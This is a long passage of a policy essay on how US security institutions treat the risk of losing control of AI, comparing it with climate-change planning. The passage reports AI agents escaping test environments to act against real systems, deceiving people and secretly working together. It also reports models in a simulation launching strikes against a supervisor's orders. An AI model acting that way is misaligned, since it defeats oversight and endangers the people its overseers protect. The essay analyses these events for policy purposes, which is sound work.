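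Even the institute has misreported the figure. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), states that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. In fact, 33 percent was the median estimate of the likelihood, not the share of respondents who expected it to happen. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen. Most respondents were not that confident. The news site Nextgov ran a headline closer to the data: *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

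### Why "outside human control" does not mean catastrophe

An AI agent that copied itself to rented servers and sent spam from them for years would be outside human control, but it would probably kill nobody. A catastrophe could also happen without any loss of control, for example if terrorists used an obedient AI system to help make a virus.

The respondents evidently distinguished loss of control from catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of AI operating outside human control by 2036 at 33 percent and the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 4 percent must think that at most about one loss of control in eight would kill 10 million people. The share would be lower than that because some of the 4 percent would come from misuse.

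Respondents may have understood "outside human control" in different ways. In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology describes the question as about AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which matches the institute's definition of loss of control. The report uses only the phrase "outside human control", which could also cover an agent that operates uncontrolled for an afternoon before somebody stops it. People who had the milder event in mind would give higher probabilities, and this may be one reason the answers varied so much.

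### The 61 percent

The institute's most quoted result is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. This percentage covers only the 56 people who gave concrete answers for both the risk and their limit. About 25 of them put the risk above their limit, nine put the two in the same range, and the remaining 22 put the risk below their limit. The 61 percent is therefore about 34 people, less than a third of everyone who took the survey.

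Some of the institute's own descriptions of the result are stronger than this. In the foreword, its chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan write of "a majority of respondents". According to one chart's heading, most experts place the risk above their threshold, though only 45 percent of the 56 did. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili presented the result as being about loss of control specifically, but respondents had estimated the risk of catastrophe from AI in general.

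Many respondents can also put the risk at or above their limit without thinking it is high. More than a third would accept only a catastrophe risk below 1 percent, and any of them who thinks the risk is 2 percent counts among the 61 percent. People may well be right to reject a 2 percent chance of 10 million deaths. But a defense planner can learn more from this result about how little risk these professionals would tolerate than about how much they expect.

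### Misuse worries them more

The researchers also asked respondents to rank their top three AI threats to US national security. Seventy-two percent included adversarial misuse, such as an enemy using AI to make biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third with security flaws in AI systems, at 39 percent each.

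We would expect this order from people trained to think about enemies. The median respondent still gave loss of control a one in three chance, so the order doesn't show that respondents dismiss it. "Ceding agency" is also an imperfect measure of that concern. It describes people gradually handing over decisions, and someone worried about a system that escapes suddenly might not have chosen it. Respondents also all saw the options in the same order, which could have favored those near the top.

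Respondents worried more about control when the question concerned military command. The top-ranked risk of military AI was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can manage, which 62 percent placed among their top three. Ninety-six percent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56 percent wanted a ban on lethal weapons that act without human authorization. Officers are used to a system where somebody is responsible for every order, and these questions fit that system better than one about superhuman machines.

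Some respondents described loss of control in similarly ordinary terms. One worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and about the human skills that might waste away. Others rejected the usual vocabulary. One wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," referring to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans in all domains) and artificial superintelligence (AI that far surpasses them). Another thought that leaders had focused too much on the risks and were holding back innovation.

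They agreed more about the government's weaknesses. Asked about gaps in the defenses against AI threats, 59 percent named the speed of response and 48 percent named laws and regulations. Several noted that no office had a procedure for acting on a sign of impending loss of control. The researchers also asked the 42 people who completed an optional section on cybersecurity whether operators could detect a rogue AI agent, intervene and restore safe behavior. Of these, 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system was built, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible.

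### Who chose to answer

The survey probably overstates how worried the wider national security workforce is. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. An Army logistics officer who seldom thinks about AI was unlikely to be invited, and might not have spent 30 to 50 minutes on the survey for $150 even if invited. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

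If nearly all 111 participants answered the question about control, about 97 of them gave a probability of at least 10 percent. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have given a lower figure, about 28 percent of the 350 people invited, a substantial minority, would still have put the chance at 10 percent or more. But this calculation cannot correct for how the institute chose whom to invite, and its contacts presumably include many people who share its interest in AI risk.

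The survey's skew toward people who work on AI is partly useful, because they may have better grounds for their estimates than other people and are likely to draft the Pentagon's AI policies. But the survey cannot show whether a typical general or budget official agrees, and those officials would have to give up money or missions to prepare for a loss of control.

### How earlier reports put the risk to officials

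Officials had heard about loss of control well before the survey. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American consulting company, published *Defense in Depth*, an action plan that the State Department had commissioned in 2022. The company had spoken with more than 200 people in government, industry and research. It named two main dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control, and warned that in the worst case advanced AI could threaten human extinction. It proposed that Congress ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power, and that the government consider outlawing publishing the inner workings of powerful models.

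The State Department stressed that the Gladstone report did not represent the government's views. Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told *Time* magazine that the report's proposed limit on computing power was extremely unlikely to become US policy, and it has not been adopted. The Pentagon similarly distanced itself from the report it commissioned in 2003 on an extreme climate scenario. But that report recommended little that anyone could object to, whereas Gladstone asked the government to restrict a growing industry, so officials could reject the plan without disputing the danger.

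In February 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. The five problems are the sudden appearance of a decisive weapon, broad shifts in national power, amateurs who become able to build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability between countries. Loss of control belongs mainly to the fourth. Mitre and Predd argued that artificial general intelligence was plausible enough to plan for, though they did not claim to know whether or when it would arrive. They also argued that a strategy meant to solve one problem could make another worse. For example, a country that hurries to build a decisive weapon before its rivals has less time to make sure it can control the result.

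That approach gives planners the familiar task of preparing for several uncertain dangers and weighing them against each other. Mitre also gave the keynote when the institute launched its survey in 2026, so much of this work comes from the same small community.

Researchers affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, wrote the third report, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025). They said that dozens of conversations with national security leaders had prompted the paper, and that these leaders kept asking what to do about the threats from AI.

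The paper's two-paragraph argument about loss of control begins with research in which AI models deceived their overseers, outdid people at personalized persuasion and showed some potential to copy themselves. A powerful system that combined these abilities could become "a novel class of threat actor". Defense planning concerns human opponents, state or non-state, and deterrence works by threatening something they value. A rogue AI would have different motivations and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". The paper calls this a blind spot in existing security doctrines.

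Most of the paper is about other matters, especially the possibility that AI will speed up science so much that weapons systems designed to last until late in the century become obsolete. It first calls for a large research effort on how AI could create threats and for closer partnerships between AI companies and the national security agencies. Both measures would give the laboratories more work. The paper also notes that governments have long been reluctant to spend scarce resources on protection against "threats that may or may not materialize", a difficulty that climate planners would recognize.

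None of the three reports was a formal government assessment. The State Department disowned one, a research organization published another, and the third was a preprint by three researchers. Still, they show that by late 2025 officials could read about loss of control in their own professional language, and that the authors closest to the defense establishment asked for study and preparation instead of a ban.

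### What the official documents contain

Most official documents treat keeping control of AI as a condition of using it well, and few treat losing control as a danger in itself. The table shows where the main documents fall on the five steps of uptake.

| Document | What it contains on control of AI | Step of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, section 1535 | Policy and a report on very advanced AI, including human override | Legal mandate; assessment due January 2027 |
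| Same act, section 1533 | Common standards for testing the Pentagon's AI models | Legal mandate |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Acceptance of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed | Mention |
| Annual Threat Assessment, March 2026 | Humans must keep control | Mention |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | A new policy on autonomous weapons, and faster adoption of AI | Policy mandate |
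| Defense authorization bills for fiscal 2027 | Human responsibility for the use of force | None until enacted |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss of control by name, and testing before release | None until enacted |

The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote in its 2026 threat assessment that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". It added that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering before widespread deployment to reduce the risks of autonomy. The assessment does not explain how people might lose control, how likely that is or what signs would precede it. The rest of the passage is mostly about economic and military competition, above all with China.

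Congress went further in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act that became law in December 2025. It ordered the secretary of defense to set up, by April 1, 2026, a committee of senior officials led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must write a policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including any that approach artificial general intelligence. It must also forecast how the technology will develop, study what adversaries might do with it, and assess "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". Its report is due on January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part must be public.

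The requirement to assess human override is the closest the law comes to addressing loss of control. It appears in a clause about the effects on commanders, while two of the committee's six main duties concern adversaries. Lawfare, a website on national security law, points out that the act does not define artificial general intelligence. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *119 S2604 IS* (2025), would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress settled on the name "Artificial Intelligence Futures", which may be easier to defend but is vaguer about the committee's purpose.

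The committee could achieve a lot or very little. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, required only one meeting every three months and set it to expire at the end of 2027. Its senior members may hand the work to subordinates who write just enough to satisfy Congress. By June 30, 2026, almost three months after the deadline, no public document showed whether the committee existed. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had written to the Pentagon in March to ask for a briefing on the committee and suggest that it focus on competition with China. The committee does have the advantage of including the Pentagon's comptroller, whose office has to check any request for money.

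Section 1533 of the same act is more practical, requiring a team to develop common standards for testing the AI models the Pentagon uses. The first assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the definition of a major system excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research, development or testing. These exclusions could cover some of the most powerful and least predictable systems.

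In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a Pentagon AI strategy stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system pursues the goals people intended for it, and poor alignment is one possible cause of losing control. Hegseth judged this risk smaller than the risk of falling behind, rather than denying that poor alignment is a risk, as he might have done with climate change.

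President Donald Trump's memorandum of June 5 contains both priorities. It gave Hegseth 120 days to speed up the purchase of the most advanced AI models and 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It also required yearly reviews so that AI systems would "respect the chain of command". The existing directive addresses who decides to fire, calling for weapons that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A supply or cyber system that escaped its operators without using force would raise a different problem.

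The defense bills for fiscal 2027 have a similar emphasis. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House draft that Basumallik and colleagues read in the summer would require the Pentagon to identify which humans are responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending an autonomous use of force. The Senate committee approved a ban on AI making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The drafts also contained provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon. These could matter more for loss of control than the weapons rules, because officials need to hear about failures to learn from them.

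Only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill names loss of control plainly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) that September, and it was not yet law in February 2026. The official U.S. Congress text lists "a loss-of-control scenario" first among adverse AI incidents, ahead of weaponization by a foreign adversary. The list also includes "scheming behavior", such as deceiving operators or hiding abilities, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Developers whose systems exceed a threshold of computing power would have to submit them for government testing before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. The bill assigns this testing to the Department of Energy, which owns Los Alamos, rather than to the Pentagon.

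Security institutions have therefore taken the first step of uptake, mentioning loss of control by name or in close paraphrase. Existing mandates cover advanced AI in general and require officials to consider human control among many other issues. The first formal assessment under those mandates was still to come in December 2026. There is no public sign that institutions routinely plan for a loss of control or set aside money for it, though some of that work could be secret.

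### The incidents of July and August 2026

The survey closed on July 15. Over the next few weeks, AI developers and others disclosed several incidents in which AI agents had left their test environments and acted against real computer systems. On July 21, OpenAI reported one that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 30, Anthropic described three from its own cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute published an incident report on August 4, and two days later *Wired* reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also escaped its test environment.

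Tkeshelashvili and colleagues added these events to their report before publishing it. They write that the agents showed they could hack from start to finish without help, deceive people and secretly work together, abilities that AI safety researchers had expected in theory. They leave open how much of the behavior came from the models and how much from badly written test instructions. They also complain that the disclosures varied in detail and rigor, which makes the incidents hard to compare.

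In the press release, Tkeshelashvili called these events "loss of control of frontier models". That is right if it means that the systems exceeded their authorized limits. But the institute's definition also requires that operators can no longer stop or reverse what a system does, and nothing in the survey report's account suggests that operators lost that ability. The incidents are better described as containment failures that could lead to a loss of control if the systems were more capable or the operators slower. Still, because the incidents had victims outside the laboratory, a skeptical official could no longer say, as was possible before July, that AI agents had misbehaved only in experiments.

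The incidents also exposed a weakness in section 1533. The agents escaped during tests, and the law's definition of a major AI system leaves out systems used only for testing.

The official response was quick but scattered. Advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, members of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to OpenAI to request a briefing, and a group of Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Concern came from both parties, which was not true of climate change in Congress by then.

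*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in early August the White House was secretly developing safety measures with AI companies, and that lawmakers attacked its approach as "ad-hoc". On September 29 the administration announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the choice to cooperate with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). An accord can take effect faster than a law, but companies can also leave it more easily, and secret measures are hard for outsiders to judge.

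A bipartisan Senate bill of October 2026 would direct the secretary of defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If the bill passed, the Pentagon would be legally required to collect information about commercial models it already uses. It could then learn of problems directly from contractors without waiting for a company to publish them.

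## How far does the climate case carry over to AI?

Climate change and AI loss of control are hard for defense planners to handle for many of the same reasons. The comparison is weaker on what armed forces would do once they took the risk seriously, because they want AI and fear that China will get ahead. They had no comparable competitive reason to warm the planet. AI has one political advantage, since concern about it has not yet split the American parties.

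| Point of comparison | Climate change | AI loss of control | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy behind the risk | None | None needed, though an escaped system could act like one | Mostly |
| Probability | Firm for heat and rising seas, disputed for wars | Disputed | Partly |
| Source of the danger | Emissions from the whole economy | A few AI companies | Partly |
| Early warnings | Scientists and campaigners | Researchers, nonprofits and the companies themselves | Mostly |
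| Military value of the cause | Fuel is necessary, but warming gives no advantage | AI speeds up targeting, planning and cyber operations | No |
| Rivals | Nobody gains by warming the planet first | China is building the technology too | No |
| Time available | Decades | Possibly a few years | No |
| Evidence | Long physical records | Tests and recent incidents | No |
| Scientific authority | The IPCC, founded in 1988 | The International AI Safety Report, first published in 2025 | Partly |
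| Party division in the US | Deep | Small so far | No, to AI's advantage |

### Where the two risks are alike

Climate change and AI loss of control can both do harm without a hostile state, so planners have no government to deter. But unlike a flood, an AI system that escaped its operators might look for weak points in a network and change its methods when blocked. This makes loss of control somewhat easier to fit into military thinking than climate change, because officers are used to opponents who react.

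Nobody can defensibly estimate the chance of losing control of AI, just as nobody could estimate the chance of a war caused by drought. But climate planners could start with flooding, which was close to certain. The nearest AI equivalents are agents that exceed their instructions or break out of a test. Such incidents happened several times in 2026, and network administrators can prepare for them without first deciding what they think about superintelligence.

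Both risks come mostly from outside the armed forces, but far fewer actors contribute to the AI risk. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner who spent the summer of 2026 reading about AI, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI laboratories and "a dozen or two states that matter". That might make AI the easier problem. The essay also points out that people hope AI will bring benefits they never expected from fossil fuels, such as a cure for cancer, which makes restraint much harder to argue for.

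The essay draws five lessons from the climate movement's mistakes, and three of them bear on defense planning. Campaigners treated 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above that figure, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. Arguments about when artificial general intelligence will arrive could cause the same problem. Campaigners also dismissed China as an obstacle to climate action, but it went on to make more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels. Finally, they expected a large enough disaster to force governments to act, but neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 did so.

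The third lesson fits what happened at the Pentagon, where storms helped justify spending but did not start the planning. The essay is mainly about winning over the public, though, and proposes a broader popular movement as the remedy. But climate change entered US defense planning mostly through laws and directives that few voters had heard of.

### Armed forces want the technology that carries the risk

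Armed forces also depend on fossil fuels, the main cause of climate change, to run their ships and aircraft. But the fuel one squadron burns has almost no effect on whether its own runway floods, whereas a commander who gives an AI agent control of a supply network directly exposes their own command to loss-of-control risk.

US forces have already made AI central to their operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's targeting platform, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, and it set up a board that can waive any testing requirements not set by law.

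Institutions find it hard to give up a technology once they rely on it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, makes this argument about nuclear weapons. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the author's summary, explains that people disagreed in the 1940s about whether the bomb threatened humanity. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built their defenses around the bomb. It also seemed to prevent major wars, so each generation of leaders had reason to keep it and leave the risk of nuclear war to the next.

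The author says only that the argument might apply to AI. Part of it fits well, because an armed force that plans its campaigns with AI will have trouble going back to planning without it. But commanders can replace one AI model with another if they have kept an alternative, whereas they could not replace the bomb.

The time available is also much shorter. The Pentagon took almost 12 years to deliver the study of bases that the retired officers had asked for in 2007. In the 2026 survey of security professionals, the median estimate for when AI would match humans was 2032, about when the Pentagon's next five-year spending plan will end. A program that takes as long as climate adaptation did could easily come too late. But planners often postponed work on climate change because it lay in the distant future, and they can't give that reason for postponing work on AI.

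### Evidence that goes out of date

Anyone can compare the water level at Langley Air Force Base today with the level in 1930, but evidence about loss of control comes from tests of particular models, which their makers soon replace. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers put 12 AI models in crisis simulations. Some models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and in some cases models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The 12 included Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since overtaken. A skeptical officer can fairly ask whether the results still apply and whether a model would behave the same way in a real crisis.

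Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, contrast AI with nuclear arms control. A 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system is safe. Researchers are trying to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, but experts do not generally accept their results as conclusive.

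Climate planners also had the IPCC to settle scientific questions. The closest thing in AI is the International AI Safety Report, a review of research led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments agreed to it at a 2023 summit in Britain, and some 30 countries nominated experts to advise on the first edition, which came out in January 2025. The experts who write the report control its content, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes it hard for them to disown the result.

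The more important difference is that in 2008 Congress could tell the Pentagon to use the IPCC's mid-range projections, whereas the first International AI Safety Report had no such projection for loss of control. It reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. Congress could still require planners to start from this honest account of the disagreement, but an engineer cannot use it to decide how large a defense to build, as he can with a sea-level projection.

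### Warnings from companies that sell the product

AI companies have warned about loss of control more prominently than oil companies ever warned about warming, and they know more about their models than anyone else. But they sell those models, and a warning that a product may become uncontrollably powerful is also a claim that it is powerful. Rules written in response to such warnings could burden smaller competitors more than the companies that asked for them.

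Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen to such a messenger. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". The company refused. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered it removed within 180 days.

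Courts have disagreed about his motives. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a different law, and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of the company's support for regulating AI (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

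The dispute was about who may limit a system's use, not about a system escaping its operators. Both sides still worried about control. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Hegseth's side argued that the company's restrictions could make a model fail during an operation, and the majority called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" deeply sobering. Claude had refused some tasks from government users. A defense official who hears "loss of control" may therefore think first of losing control to a supplier.

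Anthropic's refusal is some evidence that it meant what it said, since the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The refusal is also likely to make Hegseth's department treat the company's later warnings as part of the dispute. Other suppliers may say less, as Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests the ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

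### Officers, scientists and intelligence veterans

Retired officers know what it means for a commander when a system stops following instructions, and serving officials do not have to answer for what retired officers say. But most retired officers have no special knowledge of AI. Jack Shanahan, who co-wrote the foreword to the 2026 survey of security professionals, is an exception because he ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Financial ties could also be a problem. Critics of the 2014 climate report stressed the board members' outside interests, and a retired general who advises an AI company or a defense contractor would face the same questions.

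Scientists can say whether the danger is technically real. Those at the government's own laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest, may be the best placed because many hold security clearances and none of them sells chatbots, though their laboratories would benefit from a new research program. The experience of the atomic scientists also shows that press attention and official trust can be lost. In 1945 and 1946 newspapers extensively covered their calls for international control of the bomb. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, a comparison of nuclear and AI debates based partly on newspaper archives, finds that this interest had faded by 1950, after the Soviet Union's first nuclear test. In 1954 the government revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb.

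Intelligence veterans are used to judging from incomplete evidence and stating their confidence, but they may still ask for more certainty than AI companies can provide. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes officials asking whether someone could steal a model or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Companies can only answer that this is unlikely or would take time, which is not good enough for an intelligence official. Leicht expects such exchanges to push governments toward restricting access to the models.

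No group has the standing on AI loss of control that the retired officers had on climate change in 2007, when they could talk about bases and readiness and leave the science to others. The climate experiments suggest that speakers are most persuasive on subjects where the audience considers them expert. Explaining loss of control requires expertise in both AI and military operations, and few people have both.

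### A warning that does not yet belong to a party

American voters of both parties are worried about AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Concern about climate change has not been this evenly shared between the parties for a long time. Members of Congress from both parties have also expressed concern about loss of control.

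The Pew question was about AI in general, which people worry about for many reasons. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent named job losses as a concern and 27 percent named rogue AI, which came last. Republicans and Democrats who are equally worried about jobs could still disagree about what the Pentagon should do about an escaped AI agent.

The agreement may not last either, since climate planning also had some Republican support in Congress as late as 2017. President Donald Trump and Hegseth have already accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with "ideological posturing", as Reuters put it. Hegseth talks about climate change in similar terms. If voters come to see AI safety as the cause of one company or one party, warnings about loss of control could meet the same opposition.

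### Could a security frame make the danger worse?

The strongest objection to taking this warning to security institutions is that they may hear it as a reason to build powerful AI before China does, and to keep the work secret. A general who believes that AI could become powerful enough to escape human control may conclude that his own side must have it first. Climate advocates never faced this problem in the same form, because believing their warnings about rising seas gave the military no reason to speed up warming.

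Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why governments so often fail to act against dangers to humanity as a whole, a problem he called "macrosecuritization failure". Macrosecuritization means treating something as a threat to everyone, so that extraordinary joint action seems justified. There is no world government to declare such a threat, so the outcome depends on the great powers. The tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract of his 2023 dissertation.

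Sears argued that two stories compete for leaders' attention, one in which humanity is in danger and rivals have to cooperate, and another in which rivals threaten the nation. He thought the outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each story's supporters have inside the state, and what leaders believe about the threats they face. When the national story wins, fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the shared danger. His three main cases were the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

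Some of what security bodies have written about AI fits this account. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analyzed 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and news organizations. They counted 696 references to China in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. About 11 percent of the passages they coded in that report concerned militarization and 3 percent regulation. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 2 percent and 20 percent. They also cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence.

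Twenty-five texts are a small sample, and a commission created to consider national security was bound to write about China. But the texts come from the kinds of bodies that advocates would be trying to persuade.

Companies have used the rivalry too. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how leading laboratories moved from promising benefits for all humanity to presenting AI as a contest that one side must lose. Responsible Statecraft has traced how the industry used the race with China to fend off regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race and speculative "existential risk" has helped to justify deploying military AI that would fail the safety standards for older technologies, such as nuclear systems.

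It is hard to show that warnings about losing control of AI caused any of this. In his AI strategy, Hegseth accepted imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, so fear of losing control can hardly have been his motive. The Pentagon was already racing, but the warnings could still make the race worse by convincing officials that winning matters even more than they had thought.

The danger of secrecy is clearer. Outsiders know about the escapes of mid-2026 because companies and others disclosed them. If an agent escaped on a classified military network, other developers might never hear about it and could repeat the mistake that allowed it. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed account of how an agent broke out would help people attack the same network. But the CIA's climate center kept nearly everything secret and had few defenders when it closed.

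### The case for involving security institutions anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the United States must build superintelligent AI before China and that the government would have to take charge of the work. He thought the United States would have time to make the technology safe if it led by a year or two, but not if it led by only a month or two. In a paper in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could even make relations between the great powers more stable.

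A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to use it to work on safety. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because American scientists finished the atomic bomb after it was clear that Germany, the rival they feared, would not have one, although the war with Japan gave them another reason to continue. A lead may also be hard to keep. Lawfare published an argument that AI competition has no finish line and that other countries quickly copy what the leader discovers, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

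Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells defend a more limited role for national security. They accept Sears's warning about rivalry but argue that a country acting for selfish reasons can protect others as well. If Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the same precautions would also keep the models from terrorists. The United States gave up its biological weapons program partly to stop such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and countries negotiated a treaty only afterward. Governments also share an interest in remaining the strongest force in their own territory, which an uncontrollable AI system would threaten in Beijing as much as in Washington.

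Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue persuasively that whether national security conflicts with the safety of humanity depends mostly on how officials describe the threat and what measures they choose. Guarding a model against theft helps under almost any assumption, but a crash program to build a stronger one helps only if its builders can control it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favor managing AI as a continuing risk, through ordinary regulation where possible, over treating it as an emergency. Climate adaptation worked in much the same way, though no rival was tempting the Pentagon to do the opposite.

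Sears's theory is not settled either. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), an article on nuclear weapons and climate change, says that existing studies offer few convincing explanations for why attempts to treat either one as a common threat have failed. Hobson and Corry (2023) titled their response to Sears's earlier work *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?* The question is reasonable, because a body strong enough to protect everyone from AI would itself need close control.

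Arms control would also be difficult without security institutions, since they run the satellites and train the inspectors that verify treaties. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, but they point to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, in which rivals reduced risks by sharing information before they agreed on any limits. If advocates avoided defense ministries, the people doing this work would have heard only the argument for moving quickly on AI.

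### Would armed forces secure only their own systems?

The climate record suggests that the Pentagon would protect its own operations from AI risk without addressing the source. It raised floors and bought generators but did little about the emissions that made these measures necessary. The AI equivalent would be to test the models it buys and limit what its agents can do, without restricting what commercial laboratories build.

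Adapting to AI risk while leaving AI companies' work alone would protect the Pentagon less well than adapting to climate change did. A floodwall protects a base however much other countries emit. But the Pentagon gets its AI models from those same companies, so any hidden fault would arrive with the models, possibly within 30 days of their release. An agent that escaped from a commercial laboratory could also attack military networks from outside. Better monitoring and backup systems would help against such an attack, as they do against human hackers, but would not make an escape less likely.

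Even the narrower task is not yet being done on the scale it needs. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 made assurance (that AI systems are reliable and controllable) one of its four main aims, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. In May the Pentagon had raised the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in the staff and equipment to evaluate them.

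The Pentagon has more influence over AI companies than it had over the world's emissions. It is a large customer of a small industry, and it could buy only from developers that secure their models, report escapes and let outsiders test their systems before release. Those conditions would affect commercial development without a new treaty or a ban. In its dispute with Anthropic, however, the Pentagon used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions.

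## How can loss of control be put to a security audience without sounding alarmist?

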